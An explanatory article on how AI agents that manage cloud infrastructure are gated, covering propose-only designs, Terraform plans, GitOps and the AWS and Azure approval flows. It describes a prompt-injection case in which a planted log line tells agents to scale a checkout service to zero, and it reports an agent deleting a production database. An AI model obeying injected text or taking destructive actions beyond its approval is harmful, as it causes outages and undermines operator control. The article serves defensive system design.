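# Permission gating and propose-then-apply designs for AI agents that manage computing infrastructure

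## How infrastructure agents observe and change systems

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that investigates or changes servers, networks, databases and clusters. It consists of a language model, tools that query or alter those systems, and a program that repeatedly runs the tools the model selects and returns the results to it. Like an on-call engineer, it mostly responds to alerts about broken services by looking for the cause and repairing it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all now offer such agents to their cloud customers.

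Earlier monitoring software ran the same steps on every incident and returned a score or a ranked list of suspected causes. An agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it shows at least two of four properties: an explicit goal, a lasting record of the investigation, repeated choices about what to examine next, and a decision to stop, escalate or act when new evidence comes in.

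None of those properties requires the ability to change anything. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised a person, six investigated with read access, and two could alter a system. Commercial products have since gained more ability to make changes. In May 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still described an agent that could write only to support cases and tickets. Takayama (2026) reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that this agent first received permission to change customers' resources on 25 August.

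### The investigation loop

Suppose an online shop has a checkout service that turns a full basket into a paid order. It runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads software across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes runs programs in small units called pods, and engineers can limit how much memory each container in a pod may use. One afternoon, a new release of the checkout service mistakenly lowers that limit from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes. During the evening rush, the program needs about 700 megabytes. The operating system kills it for exceeding the limit, Kubernetes restarts it, it exceeds the limit again, and customers' payments fail.

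The loop begins when failed orders cross an alert threshold and the monitoring system starts the agent. The agent gathers evidence, such as error rates, logs and a list of recent changes, and uses it to form hypotheses. The payment provider may be slow, traffic may have outgrown the service, or the afternoon's release may have broken something. The agent can test each hypothesis with a tool call. It requests the status of the checkout pods and finds that the last few terminations were all due to lack of memory. It then compares the configuration before and after the release and finds the lowered memory limit. If the results had pointed to a different cause, the agent would have repeated the loop, or stopped and handed the matter to a person.

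AWS's own worked example also concerns a checkout service. The agent starts with three hypotheses: a configuration change 20 minutes before the trouble, a slow payment gateway, and a nearly full pool of database connections. It rules out the configuration change, which affected only the level of detail in the logs, and the gateway, which slowed down after the checkout did and so was a symptom. It then names the connection pool as the root cause, because the pool was at 94% of capacity and had filled when the trouble began. The example is a vendor's illustration, and this last inference is weaker than the first two. Connection pools also fill up when queries run slowly for some other reason, so an agent can correctly eliminate two hypotheses and still propose a change based on a correlation.

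### Calls that read and calls that change

An agent acts on a cloud only through the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the cloud accepts from outside. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares this layer to the system calls of an operating system. Engineers rarely write the requests by hand. They use programming libraries, typed commands, configuration files or a web portal, all of which produce the same API calls. Agents mostly use the same methods. Microsoft, for example, says its agent can run any command that a person could run with the Azure command-line tool.

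A "get" request fetches data without changing the system, while "post", "put" and "delete" requests create, update and destroy things. Kubernetes similarly uses "get", "list" and "watch" to read, and "create", "update", "patch" and "delete" to make changes. Any call that makes a change is a mutating action, and most designs for infrastructure agents put a gate only on these actions, a check that each must pass before it takes effect.

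The line is easy for software to find, but it is a poor measure of danger. Yang and colleagues give the example of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. Attaching another disk is an update that happens while the machine is running, and it almost certainly would not take a service down. Changing the machine's type from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper kind that the provider may take back at short notice, is also an update, but it means destroying the machine and building another, which could take a service down. A gate that checks only the kind of request therefore treats a trivial change and a destructive one alike.

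### Identities, roles and credentials

Every API call is made under an identity, which is an account belonging to a person or a program. The caller proves that identity with a credential, such as a key or a short-lived token. Administrators attach roles to the identity, and each role is a list of permissions to take particular actions on particular resources. The rule of least privilege is to grant only the permissions the task needs.

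Kubernetes checks permissions on each request. Its server looks at attributes that include the user, the user's groups and the verb, and rejects the request with error code 403 if it isn't permitted. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* gives a sample role called "pod-reader", which permits only "get", "watch" and "list" on pods in one part of a cluster. An agent with only this role can see that the checkout pods keep crashing but cannot restart them, regardless of the model's confidence or any instructions it has picked up.

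However, the attributes in this check do not include the new value that a request would set, so a role that lets the agent raise the checkout service's memory limit also lets it lower the limit further or change much else in the same configuration. Kubernetes can inspect a request's contents at a later stage, called admission control, but someone has to write the rules for it.

Vendors separate an agent's permission to change systems from its permission to read them. AWS puts the permissions for operator-approved changes in a dedicated policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which customers can choose to attach to a role. Microsoft gives its agent its own identity and lets it use an administrator's permissions for a single operation, after which it reverts to its own. Separate identities also make logs more useful, because an investigator who sees only a shared account cannot tell whether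 a person or an agent deleted something. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that a service AWS announced at its December 2026 conference gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity.

### Permission and run mode

An agent's permissions determine what it can do. A separate setting, the run mode, controls whether it must ask before using a permission it has. Microsoft's *Run modes* states that the permission and run mode conditions must both be satisfied before the agent can act.

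Microsoft's product has a Review mode, in which a person approves or denies each infrastructure change, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. In either mode, the agent can read without approval if it has permission to do so. If an agent with write permission needs to restart the checkout service, it waits for approval in Review mode but restarts the service immediately in Autonomous mode. An agent with only read permission has to request temporary access from a person, even in Autonomous mode.

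An agent's permissions are separate from its run mode, which determines whether it must ask before acting. People often confuse the two, saying that an agent "can't" touch production when they mean that it has to ask first. The cloud platform enforces permissions against every caller, while the run mode is usually a feature of the agent's own software. A bug or a wrong setting in that software can let the agent act without asking, but it cannot by itself give the agent a permission that the platform has withheld.

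### Infrastructure as code

Many teams write configuration files that describe the servers, networks and limits they want, instead of changing their systems by direct command. A tool then changes the cloud to match the files. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and Terraform is its best-known tool. Terraform keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages as they were when it last checked them. The "plan" step compares the configuration files with that record and lists what Terraform would create, alter or destroy. This step is a dry run, meaning it changes nothing. The "apply" step then makes the API calls that carry out the changes.

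An infrastructure agent can therefore repair the checkout service in two ways. It can raise the memory limit directly through the API, which takes seconds, or it can edit the configuration file and leave the change as a pull request or saved plan for others to inspect before anyone applies it. The direct method can cause drift, where the running system no longer matches the configuration file. If the file still contains 512 megabytes, the next apply may restore the faulty limit, possibly days later when someone who never heard about the incident runs it.

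Plans also go stale because other people and agents work on the same cloud. Li and colleagues construct a case in which agent A must permanently delete a virtual machine, while agent B must delete the same machine and build a replacement. B goes first, so A's deletion fails because the machine is already gone. A keeps retrying until it deletes B's replacement. Both agents do what their tasks require, but neither learns the other's purpose from the error messages.

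### Which repairs can be undone

Once the agent has found the lowered memory limit, it has four candidate fixes.

| Fix | Effect on the fault | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | Frees memory for a while; the limit stays too low | There is no setting to restore, but requests in progress and the contents of memory do not come back |
| Raise the memory limit | Removes the cause | Yes, by setting the old value again |
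| Roll back the release | Removes the cause, together with everything else in the release | Usually, by deploying the release again; not always if the release changed stored data |
| Delete and recreate the environment | None, if the configuration files still contain the low limit | No; the files can rebuild servers and networks, but not data that has no separate backup |

The restart looks the mildest and does the least good, since Kubernetes is already restarting the service every few minutes. It also causes downtime (30 to 60 seconds in Microsoft's sample approval request for a restart) and erases whatever the program held in memory, which an engineer might have wanted to examine. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which a release of a payment service fills its memory with objects it never discards. Restarting a pod may temporarily bring response times down, but rolling back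 the release removes the cause. Even after the rollback, they do not count the service as recovered until its performance against its target and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable level.

Deleting the environment has by far the largest blast radius, which is the amount of the system that one action can damage. It affects every service and database in that environment, and it might not fix the fault. An engineer would hardly consider it for a memory limit, but it belongs on the list because an agent with broad write permission can do it with one API call, as easily as it can apply a sensible fix.

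### Where the gate falls

The idea of automating only some parts of a job is much older than language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single level of autonomy may not describe a whole system.

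In the checkout case, fetching the logs is the first stage, tracing the failures to the memory limit is the second, choosing a rollback over a restart is the third, and sending the API call is the fourth. The usual design lets infrastructure agents read widely but gates changes, so it fully automates the first two stages and restricts the fourth.

The third stage is harder to classify. AWS now has its agent propose the exact operation, the target and the steps to reverse it, and nothing runs until a person approves. This approval does not guarantee that a human made the choice, because the agent has done most of the deciding by then. The person can approve or reject one option, and will see the other three fixes only by looking for them.

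Engineers and vendors take four main positions on how to control an agent's changes. In a propose-only design, the agent can only propose a change, which a person or a separate pipeline then applies. Under approve-then-execute, the agent carries out each change itself once a person has approved it. The third position is to let the agent apply low-risk changes autonomously and require approval for the rest. The fourth is to restrict what the agent can reach and keep its changes reversible, instead of requiring approval, so that a mistake does little lasting harm.

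## The case for agents that only propose changes

An agent without credentials for changing a system cannot directly take that system down, even if it misdiagnoses a fault. This is the main argument for propose-only designs, and it covers attacks as well as mistakes. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who controls one program on a cluster and makes it write a log line telling agents to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. An agent with broad write permission might do so, and the shop would stop taking orders. A propose-only agent that followed the same instruction could only propose the change.

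Podala Narasimha recommends designing safeguards as if an attacker already had full control of the agent, because safety training and system prompts make misbehaviour less likely but do not rule it out. Withholding a permission still works under that assumption, because the cluster enforces the restriction, not the model.

The protection covers only what the agent does itself. A propose-only agent can still leak secrets that it has permission to read, an outage continues while a proposal waits for approval, and a person may apply a proposal that is wrong. How serious these problems are depends partly on whether the proposal is a written plan, a saved Terraform plan or a pull request.

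### Written mitigation plans

Amazon's DevOps Agent could write plans but not carry them out from its preview in December 2025 until it gained write actions in August 2026. AWS (2025) introduced it as an agent that investigates incidents and guides teams to a resolution. CloudKeeper, a consultancy that tried the preview, saw the agent's inability to execute plans as a deliberate choice that kept people accountable. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent offers to generate a mitigation plan once it has found a root cause, and can post the plan to the ticket that started the investigation.

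Stakpak's *AWS DevOps Agent Review* (2026) shows what such a plan contains. Stakpak sells a competing agent, and its reviewer tested Amazon's on a cluster where three services kept crashing, each for a different reason. The plan began with checks that the right machine was running and that the services were still failing, in case someone had already fixed them. It then gave exact commands for each repair, followed by checks that the pods were healthy and the errors had stopped, and included commands to reverse each change. It also recommended correcting the source configuration so the faults would not return.

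One of the three repairs shows why an engineer should read the commands as well as the summary. The summary described a fix to a faulty liveness probe, a regular health check that makes Kubernetes restart a program when the check fails, but the commands removed the probe. That stops the needless restarts, but it also means Kubernetes won't restart the program if it really hangs.

The engineer still has to carry out the plan by hand. They may paste a command into the wrong cluster, mistype a value or skip the checks at the end, and no software compares what they approved with what they ran.

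### Saved Terraform plans

A saved plan removes the retyping. Suppose the online shop manages its checkout service with Terraform. The agent edits the configuration file to raise the memory limit from 512 megabytes to 1 gigabyte, then runs the "plan" command with an option that writes the result to a file. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a tutorial from the company that makes Terraform, lists what this file holds:

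- a snapshot of the configuration
- the versions of the plugins that talk to the cloud
- the values of the input variables
- the recorded state before the change
- the old and new values of each resource that Terraform would alter

These are now fixed. If someone edits the configuration file an hour later, the saved plan stays the same.

The file is not in a readable format, so the reviewer prints it with the "show" command. For the checkout service, the important lines would look like this:

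```
~ limits = {
    ~ "memory" = "512Mi" -> "1Gi"
  }

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The tilde marks a change that Terraform can make without replacing the resource. When Terraform has to replace it, the plan shows "-/+" and the words "destroy and then create replacement". In HashiCorp's tutorial, changing the value of one secret variable causes a replacement, and the last line becomes "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". That resource only generates a random name, so nothing of value is lost, but replacing a database could delete its data. A reviewer who looked only at the edited configuration would see a new value and no sign that the resource would be destroyed.

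To carry out the plan, a person runs the "apply" command with the file's name. Terraform then performs the listed operations without asking for confirmation, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* notes that nobody can add planning options at this point. Running the command therefore counts as approval, and anyone with the file and write credentials can run it. To prevent the agent from applying its own plan, a team can give it read-only credentials for planning and reserve write credentials for the person or pipeline that applies the plan. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* mentions this arrangement and warns that Terraform cannot check whether the two sets of credentials reach the same resources, so the team has to make sure they belong to the same account.

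### When a saved plan goes stale

Terraform detects stale plans using two fields in the state file, according to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. The "lineage" identifies a series of state files and is the same in all of them. The "serial" is a number that rises each time Terraform records a new state. A saved plan includes both values as they were when it was created, and Terraform applies the plan only if both exactly match the latest state.

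Suppose the checkout plan carries serial 41. Before anyone approves it, a colleague applies a change to the shop's database settings, which share the same state file, and the serial rises to 42. Terraform then rejects the checkout plan as stale, even though the two changes are unrelated, and the agent has to make a new plan for the reviewer to check. Because each apply invalidates every other plan made from the same state, HashiCorp recommends keeping only one plan outstanding at a time. That is sensible on an ordinary day but awkward in an outage when several people are trying repairs at once.

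The check also misses changes made outside Terraform, because it compares the plan with Terraform's records and not with the live system. In the same forum thread, a user found that an apply with no changes did not raise the serial, since Terraform had nothing new to record. A change made outside Terraform does not raise it either. If an engineer had used a direct command to raise the checkout limit to 2 gigabytes, the plan would still carry a valid serial, and applying it could lower the limit back to 1 gigabyte during the evening rush.

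The reviewer also doesn't see everything. Terraform marks some values as "known after apply" because the cloud assigns them later. It hides values marked as sensitive but stores them as plain text in the plan file, so an agent that can read the file can read the secrets. A plan may also list changes that the apply does not make. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes when the apply made only one, because Terraform could not read some of the data until the apply.

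Few engineers bothered to save a Terraform plan when they could simply run "apply", according to *Terraform and the dangers of applying locally*, a 2018 article from Atlantis, an open-source project that runs Terraform from pull requests. An agent or a pipeline can save a plan every time.

### Pull requests and GitOps

Git keeps every version of a set of files, and a pull request is a request for the files' owners to merge an edited copy into the main version. In GitOps, the files in the main version define how the cluster should look. A program called a controller, such as Argo CD or Flux, compares the cluster with the files and changes the cluster until it matches them. The agent needs access to the repository but no write permission on the cluster, because the controller makes the change.

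For the checkout service, the whole proposal could be one changed line:

```diff
 resources:
   limits:
-    memory: 512Mi
+    memory: 1Gi
```

Once a person merges it, the controller updates the cluster and Kubernetes replaces the checkout pods with new ones that have the higher limit.

AWS has published a pipeline that turns its agent's mitigation plans into pull requests. As AWS describes it, a finished plan starts a second agent, the coding tool Kiro, on a temporary build machine. Kiro edits the files, and the pipeline checks the result and opens a pull request with the first agent's reasoning in the description. A developer reviews and merges it, which starts the deployment. Kiro's instructions limit it to three files per repair, forbid deletions and require it to change nothing if the request is ambiguous.

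The pipeline's own checks cover the number of files, a list of protected files, and syntax. AWS does not list a check for deletions, so the rule on deletions seems to depend on the model following its instructions. Kiro can also run shell commands without confirmation, so the pipeline is limited to proposing changes only if the build machine's credentials cannot deploy anything.

An agent can be told exactly what to change and still make the change in the wrong place. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, gave models 83 small, known changes to Kubernetes configuration files and ran each five times. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its edits as diffs, a strict tool rejected nearly all of them, mostly because of wrong line numbers. A more tolerant tool accepted 96%, but 14% of all the diffs produced a wrong result with no error message. For example, a change to one service's processor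 allowance could be applied to a neighbouring service with identical settings. A reviewer could miss that because a diff shows only a few lines around the change, and the service's name may be further up the file.

Asking the same model to rewrite the whole file worked 97.6% of the time, but on six of the 83 tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. In Davineni's own tool, which succeeded in every run, the model supplies only the resource, the field and the new value, and ordinary code makes the edit. About 80 of the tasks came from a single file, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but the method is sound because a program can copy a value more reliably than a model can rewrite a file. The code cannot check whether 1 gigabyte is the right value, which Davineni leaves to the reviewer.

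### History, separation of duties and reversal

A pull request records who proposed a change, why, who approved it and what it altered. With a direct API call, a team has to piece this together from logs. A pull request also makes the change in the configuration files first, so it causes no drift between those files and the running infrastructure.

Separation of duties means that no single person or program can both write a change and put it into effect. Banks and auditors relied on this rule long before AI agents, and some infrastructure platforms enforce it through permissions. HashiCorp's *Workspace permissions* describes a Plan role in HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, for people who may propose changes that others should approve. Someone with this role can create plans but cannot apply them. A team can give the role to an agent, but the agent could then also read the state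 file, which often contains sensitive information.

Some tools separate proposing changes from applying them only in their own code. Davineni's program has an automated test to confirm that no part of it merges a pull request. The test guards against careless changes to the program, but not against someone who steals its access token. To protect against that, the repository needs a rule that stops the token from merging.

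A changed setting is simple to reverse: someone reverts the merge, and the controller restores the old value. Podala Narasimha recommends sending changes through pull requests where possible because they provide review, a history, and this way to undo changes. However, reverting a merge does not bring back deleted data. If a database was deleted, the controller may just create an empty one with the same name.

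### Delay and abandoned proposals

The obvious drawback is delay. Microsoft, whose own agent can execute changes, gives the example of a five-minute investigation followed by a ten-minute manual repair. Stakpak complains that after a 3 a.m. alert, the engineer still has to get up, read the plan and run the commands. Both companies sell agents that apply changes themselves, but AWS acknowledged the same delay when its agent could only propose them, writing that someone still had to read the findings and then write, test and deploy the fix. In the checkout failure, the shop keeps losing orders during this delay, even if the agent found the cause almost at once.

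The proposal may also go unanswered. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files on GitHub. Maintainers merged 76.3% of the requests that agents had openly made, 87.4% of those that developers had submitted with traces of an agent's work, and 78.9% of those from humans. Within the same repository, however, the first two groups' merge rates were 10.4 and 4.0 percentage points below the human rate.

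Most proposals do get an answer, usually a favourable one. Among those that maintainers closed without merging, 75.4% of the openly agent-made requests and 54.0% of the others had no stated reason. Barrak and colleagues read a sample of ten rejected upgrades from the second group and found that an automatic clean-up had closed four as stale. The proposals were mostly everyday development changes, not emergency repairs, and an engineer in the middle of an outage has more reason to respond. The agents' requests were also about four times as long as the humans', which makes each one slower to check.

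### Automatic merges and destructive plans

A design is no longer propose-only if nobody has to accept the agent's proposals. Many teams set up their repositories to merge certain pull requests as soon as the automated tests pass. If that includes the agent's pull requests, and a controller then updates the cluster, the agent can change production without human approval, even though it holds no cluster credentials. HCP Terraform has a similar setting called auto-apply. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, when this setting is on, a successful plan takes effect immediately after a merge, but a saved plan always waits for someone to confirm it.

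Even when a human merges the change, the plan that runs may differ from the reviewed one. HCP Terraform computes a preview-only plan when someone opens a pull request, then computes a new plan after the merge. HashiCorp warns that if the live system has changed in between, Terraform may make changes that nobody had the chance to review. A team can close this gap by leaving auto-apply off and reading the second plan too, but this adds another wait.

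Previews also run on files that nobody has approved yet. Anyone who can open a pull request, including an agent under an attacker's influence, may therefore be able to extract secrets passed to Terraform.

A technically valid proposal can also destroy data. Terraform doesn't check whether a change it can carry out is wise, and an agent running valid Terraform commands deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course community. Barrak and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the agents' migrations and removals might destroy resources that hold data, but they call this figure tentative because their test sample contained only three such cases. Across all types of change, the same tentative measure was lower for agents than for humans, so it is a reason to check deletions carefully whether an agent or a human proposes them.

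Software can do part of that checking. Terraform can export a saved plan in a machine-readable format that lists the actions planned for each resource, such as "delete" and "create". A pipeline can then reject any plan that deletes a database before a reviewer sees it. But the pipeline can't detect a memory limit that is too low, or a pull request that an attacker has designed to look routine. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that the quality of the review is the only control left against subtly harmful proposals.

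## The case for executing changes after human approval

An engineer who has read a repair plan and agrees with it gains little by typing out the commands. Supporters of approve-then-execute therefore want the agent to run them, but only after a person has authorised each action that changes the infrastructure.

In the checkout failure, the agent would propose the higher memory limit, and the on-call engineer would press a button to approve it. The engineer can no longer paste the command into the wrong cluster, and software can check that the call that runs is the one the engineer saw. However, the agent needs a way to obtain write credentials, which a propose-only agent never has. The design's safety therefore depends on the rules for when the agent gets those credentials and what they allow. Amazon and Microsoft have implemented these rules differently.

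### The elevated role in AWS directed actions

AWS uses the term "directed actions" for operations that an operator explicitly asks its Ops Agent to perform. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent can take read-only directed actions by default, but a customer has to turn on the ones that create or modify resources. Takayama tried the feature for the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod in the week of its release in August 2026, when the product was still called DevOps Agent. Takayama found that the customer first registers a role for the agent's changes in each account, then enables agent actions in the settings.

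The ready-made policy for this role is very broad. It permits every action on every resource outside nine services that manage accounts, identities and credentials, plus eight actions within those services that look harmless, such as listing roles. Because AWS defined the policy by its exceptions, it also covers any service that AWS launches later, unless someone edits it. Takayama contrasted this with the agent's read permissions, which AWS had restricted carefully.

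An agent that always held these permissions could delete most of what a customer owns. In the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, however, the role is a ceiling and "not a standing grant". The agent gets credentials for one change at a time:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps to reverse it, then pauses.
2. An operator approves the proposal.
3. AWS issues temporary credentials for the role and attaches a session policy, a second list of permissions that covers only the approved operation and resources.
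4. The agent makes the call, and AWS allows it only if the role's policy and the session policy both permit it.

A session policy can narrow a role's permissions but never widen them. The agent can include only actions from a supported list that AWS maintains, so approval cannot authorise an operation missing from that list. Customers who want tighter limits can replace the ready-made policy with their own, and any operation their policy omits will fail even after approval.

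### Operations the agent refuses even after approval

The agent's own software adds a further set of restrictions, which neither a broad role nor an operator's approval can override. Takayama lists three kinds of operation that it refuses:

- **Deleting resources**, such as virtual machines, storage buckets, database tables and functions. AWS wants operators to do this themselves with their own credentials.
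- **Changing permissions boundaries.** A boundary caps what an identity can do whatever its other policies grant, and it may be one of the controls on the agent itself.
- **Passing a role to a service.** Some resources run with a role that their creator assigns. An agent that could start a virtual machine with a powerful role might then act through that machine with permissions it does not have.

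If an operator asks for one of these, the agent declines, explains why and, where it can, describes how to do the job by hand.

The second and third refusals are redundant under the ready-made policy, because changing a boundary and passing a role both need permissions from AWS's identity service, which the policy already excludes. These refusals matter for customers who write their own, broader policy. The ready-made policy does permit deletion, and only the agent's software prevents it. A customer who never wants the agent to delete anything can have the cloud platform enforce this too, by denying deletions in the role's policy.

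### Effective permission as an intersection

These restrictions combine in a simple way. Let *R* be the set of calls that the role permits, *L* the set of calls on AWS's supported list, *A* the set that the operator has approved, and *G* the set that the agent's software refuses. The calls that the agent can actually make are

*E* = (*R* ∩ *L* ∩ *A*) \ *G*

where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common and \ removes the refused calls. Before anyone approves a change, *A* is empty, so *E* is empty as well, however large *R* may be. This is what AWS means by a ceiling. The session policy corresponds to *L* ∩ *A*, and the cloud platform enforces its overlap with *R* on every call. Only the subtraction of *G* depends on the agent's software.

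Using the intersection limits the harm from some mistakes. If an administrator leaves *R* far too broad, the operator's approval still limits the agent to one operation. A narrow *R* or the supported list may also stop something reckless that a hurried operator approved. But the agent can make a repair only if every set contains it, and an operator may not discover that one set lacks it until the middle of an outage.

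### Two trials in a test account

Takayama encountered that drawback immediately. The trials used two demonstration faults that AWS publishes for testing the agent. For the first, Takayama deleted an inbound rule from a database's security group, which is a set of firewall rules, so the application could not connect. The agent investigated and wrote a mitigation plan that would put a rule back. When Takayama asked it to carry out the plan, the product blocked the call. The role's policy permitted the operation, so the call was in *R*, but it was not in *L*, AWS's list of supported operations.

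The second fault affected a NAT gateway, which lets machines on a private network reach the internet without being reachable from it. The repair was to add a route, an entry that specifies where the network should send traffic, and this time that operation was on the supported list. The agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed the button, and the agent added the route. The route appeared in the AWS console, and the demonstration application recovered.

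Both faults were planted and simple, and Takayama reports one run of each. The trials confirm that the limits work roughly as AWS describes, but they are too few to show how often the agent chooses a good repair. They also suggest that the supported list does not strictly rank operations by danger. AWS may have left out firewall rules because a wrong one can expose a database to the internet. But a wrong route can cut off or divert a whole network's traffic, and restoring a missing firewall rule is a fairly ordinary repair.

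After those trials, in November 2026, AWS expanded directed actions for GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty, according to its *Document history*. A session policy has no effect on services outside AWS, so the limits there have to come from each connection's permissions and the agent's own software. In December, AWS added documentation for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time. An operator can stop the plan, roll back changes or complete some steps by hand. A plan can therefore include a repair that the agent cannot make itself, like Takayama's firewall rule.

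### Review mode on Azure

Microsoft makes Review mode the default for incident responses and recommends it for production. Each approval request shows what the agent found, the action it proposes and any likely side effects. Scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode, but a global setting caps every trigger and task. That cap defaults to Review, so a new agent waits for approval everywhere. An administrator who raises the cap for one trusted trigger should also check the scheduled tasks, because their Autonomous default may then take effect.

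The next step after approval depends on whether the agent already has the permission it needs. Microsoft sets out the combinations as follows.

| Action | Does the agent have permission? | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | Reads without asking | Reads without asking |
| Read | No | Asks a person for temporary access | Asks a person for temporary access |
| Write | Yes | Asks for consent, then uses its own permission | Makes the change at once |
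| Write | No | Asks for consent, then for temporary access | Asks for temporary access |

In Review mode, an agent that lacks permission for a write makes two separate requests, one about whether the change should happen and one about whose authority the agent may use to make it.

The second request uses the "on-behalf-of" flow in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. A program exchanges evidence that a user has signed in for a token that lets it act as that user, with no more rights than the user has. A team can therefore keep the agent's own identity read-only and let it use an administrator's permissions for a single repair, so the agent has no standing elevated role for an attacker to misuse. But an administrator's rights usually go far beyond what the repair requires. AWS's session policy makes the cloud platform reject any other operation, whereas restricting the agent to one operation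 in Microsoft's flow seems to depend more on the agent's software.

Borrowed access also limits who can authorise a change, because someone who cannot restart the checkout service cannot lend the agent the right to restart it. If the agent has its own write permission, the approved call runs under the agent's identity, so a colleague with no access to production could change it through the agent unless the team restricts who can press Approve. Security engineers call a program that can be used this way a confused deputy.

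The AWS design carries the same risk because the elevated role belongs to the agent, not the operator. AWS attributes every approval and action to the approving operator in CloudTrail, its audit log. This helps investigators afterwards but does not stop the wrong person from approving. In November 2026, AWS documented access profiles, which assign different roles to different groups of the agent's web app users. A customer might use these to let some people approve changes and others only follow an investigation.

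### Why deletions get a stricter rule

In August 2026, Microsoft stated a boundary for production systems similar to AWS's, under which the agent can read freely, needs approval to write, and cannot delete. Both companies thus treat deletion as too dangerous to allow on a single approval. If an engineer could approve the deletion of a database and did so wrongly, nothing else would prevent a loss that may be permanent. Making people delete resources themselves takes a few minutes and forces them to find and name the resource.

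The rule misses some destructive calls, because not all of them are deletions. Switching a virtual machine from "standard" to "spot", for example, counts as an update but destroys the machine. An agent could also scale a service to zero, or overwrite a configuration that nobody has saved elsewhere. The outcome of such calls still depends on whether the person approving them understands their effect.

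The rule also prevents the agent from making some legitimate repairs. A disk may be full of old files, or a failed deployment may have left behind resources that block the next one. The agent can diagnose these faults, but if the only fix is to delete something, it has to hand the work back to an engineer.

### Tying an approval to one call

Suppose the engineer approves the request to raise the checkout limit to 1 gigabyte. If the agent's software only records a "yes" in the conversation and lets the model write the API call afterwards, the engineer has approved a description of the call rather than the call itself. The model might then name the wrong cluster or fill in a different value. It might also read a malicious log line before writing the call and write a different one as a result.

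The remedy is to finalize the call before asking for approval. The model writes the complete call, including its target and every value. The software stores the call, pauses the agent and shows the stored call to the engineer. If the engineer approves, the software runs that call unchanged. The model must make a new request to change anything. Any description shown to the engineer should also come from the stored call, because a model's summary can be wrong. In Stakpak's test of the AWS agent, the summary described a corrected health check, but the commands removed the check.

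AWS's programming interface follows this pattern. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes the message that carries a person's decision back to a paused agent. It has fields for

- the tool call that is waiting
- the paused execution to resume
- the approval request that the decision resolves
- the decision itself, which is either "APPROVED" or "REJECTED".

A program sending the message may omit any of these, and AWS validates the ones that are present. The identifiers let the service match a decision to one waiting call, so approving one request does not release another.

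The message can also include the label of the button the operator pressed. AWS gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as examples. "Approve Broader" suggests that some requests let the operator approve more than the call shown. That would spare the operator some repeated questions, but they would be authorising calls they had not seen.

An identifier shows which stored call a person approved, but not whether that call has changed since. A stricter system can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the operation, target and values, when it displays the request. It then computes the hash again just before execution and stops if the two differ. AWS's session policy provides a separate check by limiting the temporary credentials to the approved operation and resources. Such policies usually don't restrict every value in a call, though. A policy that permits adding a route to a particular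 table might still permit a route to the wrong destination, so the system needs the stored call as well as the policy.

### Making approvals expire

Even an approval that matches its call exactly can come too late. A request made in the evening may still be awaiting approval the next morning, after a colleague has fixed the fault another way. A system can prevent this by cancelling requests that nobody answers within a set time.

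Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions* describes a rule for choosing when a proposal expires. The company sells an incident agent that can propose silencing an alert for a limited period, for example while engineers work on a known fault. The length of the proposed silence determines how long the proposal stays open, and it expires once the silence would no longer be useful. If someone approves a silence and then changes their mind, they can revoke it, and the software immediately deletes it from the monitoring platform. A dashboard counts expired proposals separately from rejected ones, so a team can tell whether its engineers disagree with the agent or aren't answering. It also counts changes that failed after approval.

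An alert silence has a natural end, so the deadline for approving it is easy to set. A higher memory limit stays useful for as long as the program needs the memory, so the team has to pick a deadline, such as 15 minutes or when someone closes the incident. A short deadline makes it less likely that the system has changed since the agent looked, but an engineer who takes 20 minutes to get to a computer will find that the request has expired and have to wait for a new proposal.

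The temporary credentials in the AWS design also expire, but AWS issues them after the approval, so they limit how long the agent can act but not how long the request can wait for approval.

### Checking the system again before execution

A deadline reduces the risk of acting on old information but doesn't remove it, because much can change in ten minutes of an outage. As with a saved Terraform plan, a colleague might set the checkout limit to 2 gigabytes by direct command while the agent's request for 1 gigabyte is awaiting approval. If the engineer then approves the request, the call matches the approval exactly but lowers the limit from 2 gigabytes to 1.

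To catch any change made since the agent read the limit, the software has to store the value the agent saw as well as the action it proposes. Just before execution, the software reads the limit again. If the value is no longer 512 megabytes, it cancels the request and the agent examines the system again. AWS says its agent checks that each action is safe to apply before running it and confirms afterwards that the problem is gone.

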